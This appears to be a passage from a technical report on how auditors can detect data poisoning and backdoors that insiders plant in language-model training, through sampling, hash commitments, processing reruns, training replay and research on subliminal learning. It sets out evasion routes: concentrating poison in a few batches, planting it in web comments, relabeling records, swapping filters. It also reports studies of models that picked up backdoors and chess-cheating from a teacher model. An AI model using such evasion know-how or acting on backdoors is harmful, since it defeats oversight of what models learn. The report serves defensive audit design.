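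Auditors can get a similar benefit without a program by starting with the parts of the data most likely to contain poisoned documents. Suppose 1% of the example pretraining set, or 2.6 million documents, were added after the developer's filters had run. If an insider put all 250 poisoned documents there, reviewers would need to read only 1.2% of that part, or about 31,000 documents, which would take about 520 hours.

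The auditor can't be sure that the insider put the poison in the late additions. If reviewers can read only 31,000 documents, sampling them at random from the whole training set gives a 3% chance of finding the poison. Sampling only from the late additions gives a chance of 95% multiplied by the probability that the poison is there. Even if that probability is only 10%, the chance is 9.5%, about three times as high. But reading more of the late additions could never raise it above 10%. Sampling by risk is therefore better when reviewers can read relatively few documents, and random sampling is better when the auditor needs high confidence and reviewers can read enough documents to reach it.

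Late additions are a sensible place to start because they may have bypassed the filters. An insider also has a reason to add poison late, since later clean training can weaken a backdoor, as it did for Souly and colleagues. Text that the developer's own staff wrote also deserves attention, because there is usually little of it, insiders can easily access it, and the auditor can ask the writer to explain any strange examples. If an auditor has already examined an earlier model's data, the documents added since then are a better use of time than the ones both models share.

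Reviewers can cover small and unusual sources quickly because the share they must read depends only on *k*. If a source has 10,000 documents and 250 are poisoned, reading 119 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reviewers could cover a hundred such sources in about 200 hours. An insider who hid poisoned documents in a small source would run a serious risk of being caught, and would do better to use the main web crawl.

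An insider who knows which places the auditor will check first will avoid them. The auditor should therefore use part of the reading time on documents drawn at random from the whole training set. If the auditor splits the hours equally between the two kinds of sampling, each takes at most twice as long to reach a given level of confidence as it would with all the hours, and the insider has no completely safe place to hide poisoned documents.

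Sampling by risk also relies on labels such as "added in the last week" or "written by staff", which come from the developer's records. An insider who can edit those records could relabel a staff-written document as a web page, and reviewers would then have to find it among 260 million others.

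## What a commitment to every document adds

An insider who can edit the developer's records can relabel or delete a poisoned document before an auditor looks for it. With a content commitment, which contains a fingerprint of every document, the insider has to do this before the developer hands the commitment over, because any later change to the set is detectable. The fingerprints also let an auditor check each document against the sources the developer declared, which a manifest or a random sample can't do.

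### From 260 million documents to 32 bytes

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

For the example pretraining set, a list of 260 million hashes takes up about 8.3 GB. The text itself takes up roughly a terabyte, at an assumed four bytes per token, so the hashes add less than 1%. A Merkle tree condenses the whole list into a single hash. With four documents, A to D, it works like this:

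1. The developer hashes each document, which gives four hashes.
2. The developer joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same with C and D. Two hashes remain.
3. The developer joins those two and hashes them once more. The result is the root.

Changing one comma in C changes its hash, which changes the hash of the pair containing C, which changes the root. The developer publishes the root or deposits it with the auditor. The procedure is the same for 260 million documents, but with 28 rounds of pairing instead of two.

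To prove later that C belonged to the set, the developer supplies the text of C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with the other two values in the same order, and checks that the outcome equals the root. The auditor never sees A, B or D. The number of extra hashes grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents, according to *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes this method for paying data suppliers. The example set needs 28 extra hashes, or 896 bytes per proof. A set of 100 billion documents would need 37, and its full list of hashes would take 3.2 terabytes.

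Developers can hash more than a document's text. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for verifying training runs, includes each item's position in the hash, which fixes the order as well as the content. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each hash also covers the record's source, its license and a fingerprint of its preprocessing. An insider could then pass off a staff-written document as a web page only by changing its label before the commitment.

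Adding a random number, called a nonce, to each document before hashing it protects the developer. Without nonces, anyone with the list of hashes could hash a newspaper article and see whether the developer had used it. But once a hash covers anything besides the text, identical texts no longer have identical hashes. An auditor then needs the nonces and labels too to match documents, or a second, confidential list of hashes of the text alone.

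A commitment fixes the content of a training set but does not show whether that content is safe. If the set contains 250 poisoned documents when the developer computes the root, the root covers them too, and each would pass a membership proof. Nor does a commitment prove that the developer trained the model on the committed set. The sensible precaution is to commit when data arrives, after filtering, after removing duplicates and just before training, which shortens the time in which an insider can alter the data without a record.

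### Comparing the set with its sources

An auditor can rerun the declared processing on the declared sources and use the fingerprints to check whether it produces the same documents. The declaration doesn't explain any committed document that the rerun doesn't produce.

Suppose a developer declares that its training data came from one source, an archive of 1,000 web pages, which it filtered and then deduplicated. The committed training set has 500 documents. When the auditor repeats these steps, the filter leaves 620 documents, and removing 120 duplicates leaves 500. The totals agree, so an exact source-level manifest would have raised no suspicion.

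The auditor then compares hashes and finds 496 matches. Four committed documents match nothing in the rerun, and four documents from the rerun are missing from the committed set. One of the unmatched committed documents is nearly identical to one from the rerun, because the two runs kept different copies of a duplicated page. The other three resemble nothing in the archive, so somebody replaced three documents, and the auditor can now ask who did it and why.

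Unlike sampling or screening, this comparison doesn't depend on the recognition rate *r*. A poisoned document has no source, so it ends up on the list whether it reads like ordinary technical prose or gibberish. This advantage holds only if the list is short enough for the developer to account for every item. In the example pretraining set, the list's length depends almost entirely on how well the rerun reproduces the unpoisoned documents.

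| Innocent documents the rerun fails to reproduce | Unexplained documents, including 250 poisoned | Documents to read for a 95% chance of finding one, *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 26,250 | 310 |
| 0.1% | 260,250 | 3,100 |
| 1% | 2.6 million | 31,000 |
| No comparison made | 260 million | 3.1 million |

Even if a rerun gets 1% of the documents wrong, reviewers have a hundredth as many to read. But that still leaves 2.6 million documents, too many to trace one by one, so reviewers have to judge them by content, and *r* matters again.

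Changing a single character in a document changes its exact hash, so if the rerun handles line breaks differently, all 260 million documents could fail to match. The auditor can shorten the list by pairing each unexplained document with the most similar document in the rerun, but should examine the differences between the two texts rather than discard the pair. An insider who poisoned a real page by altering one paragraph would produce such a pair.

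### What a rerun requires

Web pages change and disappear, so the auditor has to work from stored copies of what the crawler fetched. This archive is much larger than the training set. The Olmo 3 team started with about 80 web documents for every one that reached its pretraining mix.

The insider also has to be unable to alter the archive, because a document planted there would pass through the rerun and be counted as explained. For pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, the auditor can download an independent copy. For a developer's private crawl, the best available substitute is a commitment made as the pages arrive. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people for any change to a dataset, and periodic re-hashing to confirm that nothing has changed. They also recommend stable web addresses and timestamps for pretraining data,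 and a log of every filter and transformation.

American security agencies already advise some of this. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued *AI Data Security* with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. The guidance covers the whole life of an AI system and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), calls for detailed records of how a developer obtained, processed and modified its data, and for signed ledgers that allow additions but no deletions.

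The rerun must use the same version of every filter, including the thresholds and any trained classifier. Banerjee and Aarne warn, however, of "algorithm swap attacks", in which an attacker replaces a filter with a less accurate one. If an insider did that to let a planted web page through, the auditor's rerun would use the same bad filter and reproduce the poisoned set. The auditor therefore needs to know who approved each version. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest testing filters with known malicious samples that a sound filter should catch.

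Duplicate removal is the step most likely to give different results when an honest developer processes the same data twice. When several pages are near-copies, the program keeps one, and its choice can depend on random numbers or on which machine finishes first. In the Olmo 3 data, this step discarded about 3 billion near-copies, and a second run could keep many of them instead of the ones kept the first time. Developers can prevent most of these differences by fixing the random seed and the processing order, or by recording which copy they kept. Few have had a reason to, since the copies are equally good for training.

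Finally, the auditor needs to see the text or have a trusted computation performed on it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) identifies the step from raw data to training input as a gap in existing schemes. A developer could in principle provide a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but the paper finds that such proofs are rare for the selection and transformation of training data. An auditor working inside the company could instead run the programs directly. Specialized hardware is another option.

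### Trials and their costs

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses processors that isolate a program from the machine's owner. The hardware signs a statement containing fingerprints of the input data, the program and the output. A verifier can then confirm that a particular program produced the processed dataset from a particular source dataset, without seeing either dataset.

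The preprocessing test used about 740,000 records, a hundredth of a collection of books. When the data fitted into protected memory, fingerprinting added 0.44% to the running time. It added about 60% when the program read from an ordinary disk, because an attacker could alter the disk at any moment and the program had to fingerprint each record on arrival. Training a small model on the full collection took only 5.9% longer with data on disk, since training does far more work per record.

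In the slower preprocessing test, fingerprinting took about 2.6 milliseconds per record. At that rate, the 260 million documents of the example set would need around 190 processor-hours, or a day on eight processors. A raw archive 80 times as large would need about 15,000 processor-hours. Whole documents would take somewhat longer than the test records, which averaged under 100 bytes, but most of the time went on a fixed calculation for each record. This is little computation compared with pretraining. But the largest dataset in the test was only a few gigabytes, and a system spread over thousands of machines might not run as smoothly.

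The signed statement is also reliable only if its assumptions hold. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume the chipmakers are trustworthy and exclude physical attacks on the hardware, which an insider with access to a data center might be able to attempt. If the source dataset already contains a planted document, the hardware will still correctly certify that the output came from that dataset.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a broader system, built at Intel Labs, that covers data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. Each step produces a signed record that includes a fingerprint of the previous record, and the records go into an append-only log. Training overhead stayed below 8% in preliminary tests of fine-tuning two existing models. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that Atlas fingerprints whole files. It could therefore show that a dataset changed between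 two steps, but not which documents changed.

No published trial appears to have compared a full pretraining set with its sources document by document. These small tests suggest that the hashing would take a manageable amount of computation. Nobody knows how many innocent documents a rerun would fail to reproduce. That number matters more than the hashing because it determines whether the list of unexplained documents has hundreds of entries or millions.

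### Searching back after a discovery

A committed training set can also help after somebody finds a backdoor. Suppose a user discovers, a year after a model's release, that a certain phrase makes it ignore its safety training. Investigators can search the training set for the phrase. An insider can't secretly delete the documents that contain it, because their hashes would remain with no matching text. This only works if the developer keeps the text, since nobody can search a hash for a phrase.

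If the search returns 250 documents, their records should show when each one entered the dataset and through which account. Investigators can then examine everything else added through that account and check which other models were trained on the same documents. They would still need to establish who was using the account, because an outside attacker may have stolen an engineer's password.

Searching at this scale is practical. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that finds passages of a model's answer in its training data. For the largest of the three models it supports, the tool covers every stage of training, 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens in all. Its index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows, so a program can find a phrase in about 40 steps, much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. Tracing one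 answer took 4.5 seconds on average on a single machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and 40 terabytes of fast disk. If storage grows in proportion to the text, the example pretraining set would need a little over 2 terabytes.

The tool finds only exact matches, and Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The restriction to exact matches matters most when investigators have seen the bad behavior but don't know the trigger. A model that learned to insert flaws into software will write new code with different variable names, so its output may match nothing. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed identifiers. For passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.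 It did better than that method on very short passages, because those seldom contained a renamed identifier.

Knowing the trigger doesn't always make the poisoned documents easy to find, either. The more effective trigger in Hu and colleagues' agent experiment was an ordinary type of file path, which would appear in many harmless documents. If the trigger is a topic or the length of the input, there is no phrase to search for.

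Methods that estimate how much each training example influenced an answer would address causation directly, but Liu and colleagues consider them too expensive for trillions of tokens. Banerjee and Aarne list finding the examples behind a known behavior as an open problem. They expect it to be easier than general screening, because there may be few behaviors bad enough to be worth searching for. In post-training, investigators can test the cause more directly by removing the suspected examples from the set of 100,000, repeating the training and checking whether the behavior disappears. Doing that for pretraining would mean paying for the whole run again.

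The search also depends on someone noticing a symptom. A secret loyalty might never be noticed if its only effect is slightly worse advice to the principal's opponents. For cruder backdoors, the lasting record should somewhat deter insiders, since one who escapes detection during the audit can still be identified years later.

### Text planted on the public web

A comparison with the declared source cannot reveal text that someone planted on a public web page before the crawler collected the page, because the source contains that text too.

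Graf and colleagues estimated how often such text would reach a training set through public comment sections. They used archived pages from Common Crawl and posted nothing on live sites. They replaced real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the open processing steps of Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3. Each percentage below is a share of what passed the previous step.

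| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps | 0.13% |

Removing duplicates made no difference. The planted text had little effect on filtering, as 5.5% of the altered pages passed all three filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Advertisements proved useless for planting text. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in archived pages.

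At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. On pages that have one, about 6,300 comments would be enough if every site accepted them. But in a larger count of pages with comment sections, only 23% accepted comments from people without an account, and the estimate ignores spam protections that aren't visible in an archived page.

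The figure of 250 is also doubtful here because it comes from documents averaging 1,680 tokens, whereas a 37.5-word comment has about 50. Two hundred and fifty such comments would contain only 3% as much poisoned text as the documents that made models produce gibberish, and nobody has shown that this is enough.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poisoned documents. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents. Trigger phrases meant to unlock harmful answers survived in only 6.7%, and garbled text in 1.2%. Rewriting therefore protects against backdoors with odd triggers, but much less against plain opinions. It also makes the auditor's comparison harder, because a rewritten page no longer matches its source.

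Later training weakened the planted opinions. In the largest model (1.3 billion parameters), poison making up 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the favored company by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 points after supervised fine-tuning. All of these results depend on one open processing pipeline, and the crawlers and filters at large AI companies may behave differently.

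An insider could also avoid leaving an unexplained document by posting the text on a public site for the crawler to collect. Someone who knows which sites the crawler visits and how the filters work would have better odds than 0.13%, though nobody has measured how much better. Unlike writing directly into the dataset, this could fail, and other people might notice the text on the site.

Graf and colleagues suggest comparing snapshots of the same page from successive crawls and treating pages with new comments as higher risk. They also propose handling comments separately from the main text, or giving less weight to pages that anyone can write on. An auditor could use the same information to decide which documents to sample. This information would not show which comments are malicious, and new comments are a normal part of the web.

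### Data with no outside source

The auditor cannot do a rerun for text that the developer's staff, contractors or models wrote for training, because there is no earlier original. Most post-training data is of this kind. For it, the auditor has to rely on records of who or what produced each example, and on those records being hard to forge.

Suppose the 100,000 post-training examples consist of 60,000 from contractors, 30,000 from language models and 10,000 from the developer's own staff. Contractors can hash the examples they deliver and send the hashes directly to the auditor. If only 59,960 of the contractors' examples match, somebody changed the other 40 after delivery. This check protects against an insider at the developer, but not against one at the contractor. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into how suppliers could give stronger assurances, such as an auditable chain of custody.

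For the 30,000 generated examples, the records should identify the exact model version, the prompt, the settings and the time. An auditor could regenerate some of the examples, but differences between machines can change a few words, so even accurately recorded examples may not match exactly. A signed log made during generation is more dependable. Banerjee and Aarne consider the model's identity especially important because some hidden traits can pass from one model to another that shares its origins. Accurate records can't rule out that the generating model was compromised, since its poisoned output could be recorded just as accurately.

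The 10,000 staff-written examples are the hardest to check and the easiest for an insider to reach. Each should carry the names of its author and a second person who approved it. An insider could still write a poisoned example, but would have to sign it, persuade a colleague to sign it too, and leave both names in a record that neither can alter. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that such controls slow researchers down, which is one reason companies haven't adopted them. The second signature also gives little protection if the insider can choose who signs, as an executive often can.

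## Checking that the model was trained on the declared data

An auditor needs evidence that the committed documents, and nothing else, produced the finished parameters. Holding a fingerprint of every document, rerunning the processing and tracing each unexplained document to an innocent cause don't show what the model was trained on. If an insider feeds the training program 250 documents from somewhere else, the model gets the backdoor while the committed dataset stays clean.

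### Records of a training run

Each batch of text produces one training step. Assuming a realistic batch size of 4 million tokens, the example pretraining run of 260 billion tokens has 65,000 steps.

During training, a developer can save checkpoints, the order of the batches, the random seeds that fixed the starting parameters, and logs of what the training machines read. The logs are the easiest to keep but the least trustworthy alone, because an insider who can change what the program reads can probably also change what it logs. The other records allow a stronger check, in which an auditor loads a checkpoint, trains on the batches that the developer says came next, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the original run included undeclared text between those two checkpoints, the auditor's result should differ from the second one.

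Replay uses the developer's own program, so somebody also has to read that program. If the poisoned text were hidden in it, replay would reproduce the poisoned model perfectly.

### What the 2023 tests could catch

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a protocol that uses these records. The developer gives the auditor a "training transcript" containing the data, code and checkpoints, and the auditor looks for signs that it is false.

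The method first prevents the developer from choosing the batch order. A program hashes every document, combines the hashes with a small random number, and uses the result as the seed for both the starting parameters and the batch order. Changing one character in one document gives a completely different order. A developer who trained on one dataset therefore can't practically invent a second dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

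The next test relies on the fact that a language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, an advantage that then fades. At each checkpoint, the auditor compares how well the model predicts a sample of the documents supposedly just used in training with how well it predicts documents held out of training. Sampling 1% of the documents takes about 1.3% of the compute of the original run, not counting any replay. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the test could distinguish training segments that used all the declared data from segments that skipped as little as 5% of it.

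Added data is harder to detect, because the auditor can't test the model's memory of a document without knowing that it exists. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists membership inference as another possible approach. These methods guess from a model's behavior whether it trained on a given text, so they have the same limitation.

Choi and colleagues simulated adding data to a single segment of 1,000 steps, either 50% more text from the declared source or 5% more from a different one, computer code. The memory test detected neither addition. But the parameters moved visibly further in the altered segment than in its neighbors, and when the team replayed the segment, the result was further from the reported checkpoint than honest replays were from one another.

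A segment in that experiment held about 490 million tokens, so the smaller addition was about 25 million. That is nearly 60 times the 420,000 tokens that implanted gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Even if an insider put all 420,000 tokens into one segment, those tokens would make up less than 0.1% of it. Choi and colleagues say that their method does not address small additions and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. An insider could also hide the extra movement by leaving out an equal amount of declared text. The protocol does not specify how large a discrepancy should count as suspicious, so it has no general rate of false alarms or misses.

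### Why honest replays disagree

The auditor has to tolerate some discrepancy because computers round numbers, which makes the result depend on the order of the arithmetic. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504, then 1, gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format can't represent, so it is rounded to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different models of GPU split them differently. In one short multiplication, an Nvidia L40S returned 0 and an A100 returned 0.002.

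Over a full run, such differences can produce an effectively different model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model twice more from its original seed, with the same data in the same order. They then gave all the models the same kind of safety training and recorded which of 3,212 adversarial prompts each one failed to refuse. Models built on the same pretraining run had almost identical weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.985. Models from separate runs with the same seed had a correlation of only 0.844, barely above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. An auditor who repeated all of pretraining on ordinary hardware would therefore learn very little from getting a somewhat different model.

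Short replays are easier to compare because the differences have less time to grow. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that tiny disturbances reliably send training off course in its earliest phase, but this sensitivity falls quickly as training continues.

A test built for the purpose might distinguish the effect of one poisoned document from this noise after a single training step, but none of these studies tried it. A document of 1,680 tokens makes up 0.04% of a 4-million-token batch, while storing a single number in bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used for training, can introduce a rounding error of up to about 0.4%. However, many of those errors cancel out over billions of parameters, while a document pushes the parameters in a consistent direction. After 1,000 steps, detection is much less likely because the document is then 0.00004% of the text and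 the noise has accumulated. Any tolerance loose enough to accept an honest replay of that length would almost certainly accept one extra document too, and quite possibly all 250.

Badash and colleagues also object to tolerances because nobody has shown that a "small enough" discrepancy is safe when it is caused by an adversary who may know the threshold.

### Exact replay and its price

If replaying the training run gives exactly the same bits, the auditor doesn't have to allow for numerical differences, because even one extra document would change the result and its hash.

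The easiest way to reproduce a training run exactly is to rerun it on the same kind of machine. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the US Software Engineering Institute's view that people exaggerate the difficulty, and that careful control of seeds and parallelism makes it an ordinary engineering problem. According to the more cautious guidance for PyTorch, the most common training software, developers can make training repeatable on a given platform and software version, but exact results are not guaranteed across GPU types. An auditor working inside the company could use its machines, but an outside auditor might not have the same type of GPU, and would also have to match the way a large cluster adds up results from thousands of processors.

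Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got exactly matching training results across three types of GPU. The developer trains at higher precision than needed, rounds after each operation, and logs the rounding direction for values near a rounding boundary so that the auditor can round the same way. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The size of the log is a bigger obstacle. For GPT-2, the log took up 18 MB for a step of only 512 tokens. At that rate, 260 billion tokens would produce about 9 petabytes, and a 13-billion-parameter model would require more logging per token.

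*Hawkeye* requires nothing extra from the developer. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of Nvidia GPU order and round their sums, and wrote a program that repeats the arithmetic on an ordinary processor. The program's results matched the GPUs' in every test, but it reproduces only matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, not a whole training run.

The most complete demonstration is Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter model from the company Gensyn, described in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). The developers trained it on 400 billion tokens and fixed the order of every sum. The seed and the list of data files determine the sequence of documents, so anyone can work out which text belongs in any step. At each of the 80,957 steps, the cluster hashed the batch, the parameters and the rest of the training state. The developers released the data and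 a checkpoint for every 100 steps. They also released a tool that replays any step on a single machine, even on a laptop processor, and checks the result against the published hash.

Donaghy and colleagues report that their version took about five times as long as ordinary training on six machines joined by a slow network, which held back the ordinary software more than theirs. On one machine, it took 6.8 times as long. Both figures depend on an 8-bit number format that made their version faster. With the usual 16-bit format, it took twelve times as long as ordinary training on one machine. These comparisons exclude hashing, which took about 6 of the 28 seconds in a typical step, though the team expects to remove most of that. The measurements are the company's own, and the library that does the arithmetic is proprietary.

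Two other approaches would not require the auditor to replay any training. One is a zero-knowledge proof of each training step, but according to Srivastava and colleagues, a 2024 system needed 22 minutes to prove one step on 16 small images for a model with 10 million parameters. The other is secure hardware, which slowed training only slightly in small tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues. However, Srivastava and colleagues warn that all of the hardware's guarantees fail if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

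### How much of the run to replay

Suppose exact replay is available and an insider has scattered 250 undeclared documents through the example run, so that they fall in about 250 of its 65,000 steps. If the auditor replays *n* steps chosen at random, the chance of missing every affected step is about (1 − *n*/65,000)^250, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 780. That is 1.2% of the run, the same share as in the sampling formula for documents, but this formula omits *r* because no human has to recognize the poisoned documents.

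Poison is much harder to catch if the insider concentrates it in a few steps. In one of the Pythia tests, five batches were enough to implant a switch to German that faded only slowly. If *n* of the run's 65,000 steps are checked, the chance of missing all five poisoned steps is (1 − *n*/65,000)^5. Reducing that chance to 5% requires checking about 29,300 steps, or 45% of the run.

Even that is optimistic, because the auditor needs the exact state of training just before a step to replay it. A checkpoint for the 13-billion-parameter model would be about 130 GB in the format used for Open-1B, and few developers would save one at every step. If checkpoints are further apart, the auditor has to replay the whole segment between two of them. This hardly affects the search for scattered documents. But if the poisoned documents are all in five consecutive batches, they nearly always fall inside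 one segment, and the auditor has to replay almost every segment to be confident of including that one.

| Checkpoint saved every | Storage | Steps to replay, 250 scattered documents | Steps to replay, five consecutive batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 8.5 petabytes | 780 (1.2%) | 29,300 (45%) |
| 100 steps | 85 terabytes | 800 (1.2%) | About 62,000 (95%) |
| 1,000 steps | 8.5 terabytes | 1,000 (1.5%) | About 62,000 (95%) |

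Random replay therefore works well only if the insider spreads the poison out instead of packing it together. The auditor can replay the whole run, but that takes at least as much computation as training did. Donaghy and colleagues suggest dividing the work among many volunteers, which suits an open model better than a secret one. The auditor can also save computation by first replaying the segments in which the parameters moved unusually far. Closely spaced checkpoints help with this because five added batches make up 5% of a 100-step segment but only 0.5% of a 1,000-step one, and the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was 5%. This method might not detect an insider who swapped batches instead of adding them.

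The alternative is to check every batch without repeating the training. If a seed determines the order of the data, the auditor can compute the hash that each of the 65,000 batches should have and compare it with the hash recorded when the machines loaded the batch. This takes one pass through about a terabyte of text. It catches five bad batches as reliably as 250, provided that the insider couldn't forge the record. Preventing forgery is the best argument for having secure hardware sign the record. Random replay can then check the records, because retraining on the batch that matches a forged hash would not reproduce the recorded parameters.

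A developer should record every batch, even if the auditor will replay only 1% of them. The auditor must choose which batches to replay after the records are fixed, because an insider who knew the choice in advance could put the poisoned documents in other batches.

An auditor can replay all of supervised fine-tuning instead of a sample. At 1,000 tokens each, the 100,000 post-training examples come to 100 million tokens, or 0.04% of the pretraining text, so replaying them all several times would still take little compute. Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates its own attempts during training, so the developer has no dataset to commit to beforehand. Choi and colleagues exclude it from their protocol for that reason. A developer could log each attempt and its reward during training, and an auditor could replay the updates from the log, but the auditor would need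 some other way to check that the attempts and rewards were genuine.

A mismatch can come from sabotage, a faulty chip, or an engineer's unrecorded decision. During the Open-1B run, unusually large gradients in two batches triggered a safety rule that skipped ten updates, and an auditor who didn't know the rule would have found ten steps that failed to match. To locate the first mismatch, Srivastava and colleagues compare the two parties' hashes at the midpoint of a segment, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. In a 1,000-step segment, this takes about ten comparisons and leaves investigators with one batch of roughly 4,000 documents to examine.

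### What developers would have to keep

Storing the checkpoints and hashes is feasible. In the example, checkpoints every 100 steps would take up 85 terabytes, about twice the disk space that the public tracing tool for Olmo models uses. The hashes for all 65,000 steps would take up 2 megabytes, and the developer could send each one to the auditor as the step finishes, so that nobody could make up a false history later.

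Speed is a much stronger objection. No company competing to release the next model is likely to accept training that takes five times as long, and Donaghy and colleagues trained on a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, partly because of that overhead. Their method lets anyone replay the training on almost any hardware. An auditor with access to the developer's own machines needs exact repeatability on only one type of machine, which should add less overhead, though none of these papers measures it on a large cluster.

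Developers also have good reason to worry about secrecy. Choi and colleagues' protocol gives the auditor access to the training data, the code and the parameters, which are nearly everything a rival would want to steal. The last few of the 650 archived checkpoints are almost as valuable as the finished model. Choi and colleagues suggest that the auditor could hold only hashes, and that the files themselves could be loaded only on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. For developers with unusual hardware, they propose that the auditor pick a segment of training and have the developer rerun it in-house, saving checkpoints closer together. The auditor would then pick a shorter segment between those checkpoints and repeat the process until the segment was small enough for the auditor to replay independently.

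## Insertions that leave no suspicious document

Some data changes a model in ways that a reader can't work out from the text. A model could therefore have a behavior that nobody declared, even if an auditor had read every document in its training set and confirmed by replay that it trained on nothing else.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported the clearest example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the usual design, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a researcher gives one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats, and has it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researcher then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, and the student often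 picks up the trait. In one of the paper's tests, fine-tuning on 10,000 lists from a wolf-loving teacher raised the share of a Qwen student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. The recognition rate *r* for such lists is effectively zero.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a teacher model's number lists can pass on a backdoor, not just a harmless fondness for wolves. Their teacher, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. The researchers trained three students on about 90,000 of its number lists, which contained no names and no French. On average, the students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names (15.0% to 38.8% across students), and never to prompts with male names or no name. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game that it could win only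 by tampering with it. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

These students trained on the lists and, at each position, on the probabilities that the teacher gave to the possible next tokens, a common technique when developers train one model to imitate another. When Dubiński and colleagues used the lists alone, the backdoor needed 4.5 million lists. The share of French answers to female names peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

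Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested an extreme version of subliminal learning in which the student model wrote its own training text and the teacher model supplied only the probabilities for each next token. The student still acquired the teacher's preference. An auditor with the complete text of that training set would have nothing that the teacher wrote. A fingerprint of the text doesn't cover the probabilities, so a content commitment could miss the most important part of the data.

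So far, subliminal insertions have been large. Ninety thousand lists would make up nine-tenths of the example post-training set, and 4.5 million would be 45 times its size. The teacher's data also made up nearly all of these students' training data, so the experiments don't show whether a hundred such examples would have any effect in an ordinary mix. Tang and colleagues found that when the student had the teacher's probabilities, a few hundred distinct texts, each reused many times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. But for now, an auditor should expect this kind of insertion to look like a substantial, properly declared source of machine-generated data.

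### Whether teacher and student must be related

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Later tests mostly found the same pattern. Dubiński and colleagues trained students on data from Qwen teachers that were good at counting letters. The accuracy of Qwen students rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, but a student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models and found no transfer in either direction.

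*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must start from the same parameters for the trait to transfer. On this account, the trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and a student can connect that change to the same trait only if its internal structure closely resembles the teacher's.

Tang and colleagues dispute that this is necessary. They varied the starting parameters, the order of the data, the text collection, the model size and the architecture, and found some transfer in every case, though it was usually much weaker. They counted a run as a success if the student's preference was stronger than every control student's. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and data orders, 19% succeeded,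 with a median gain of 0.8 points, although the largest gain was 61.1. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities acquired its preference in 26 of 30 pairings of different models.

An auditor should therefore treat a shared base model as a strong risk factor but not a precondition. A developer may introduce this risk factor unintentionally by generating training data with its own earlier models.

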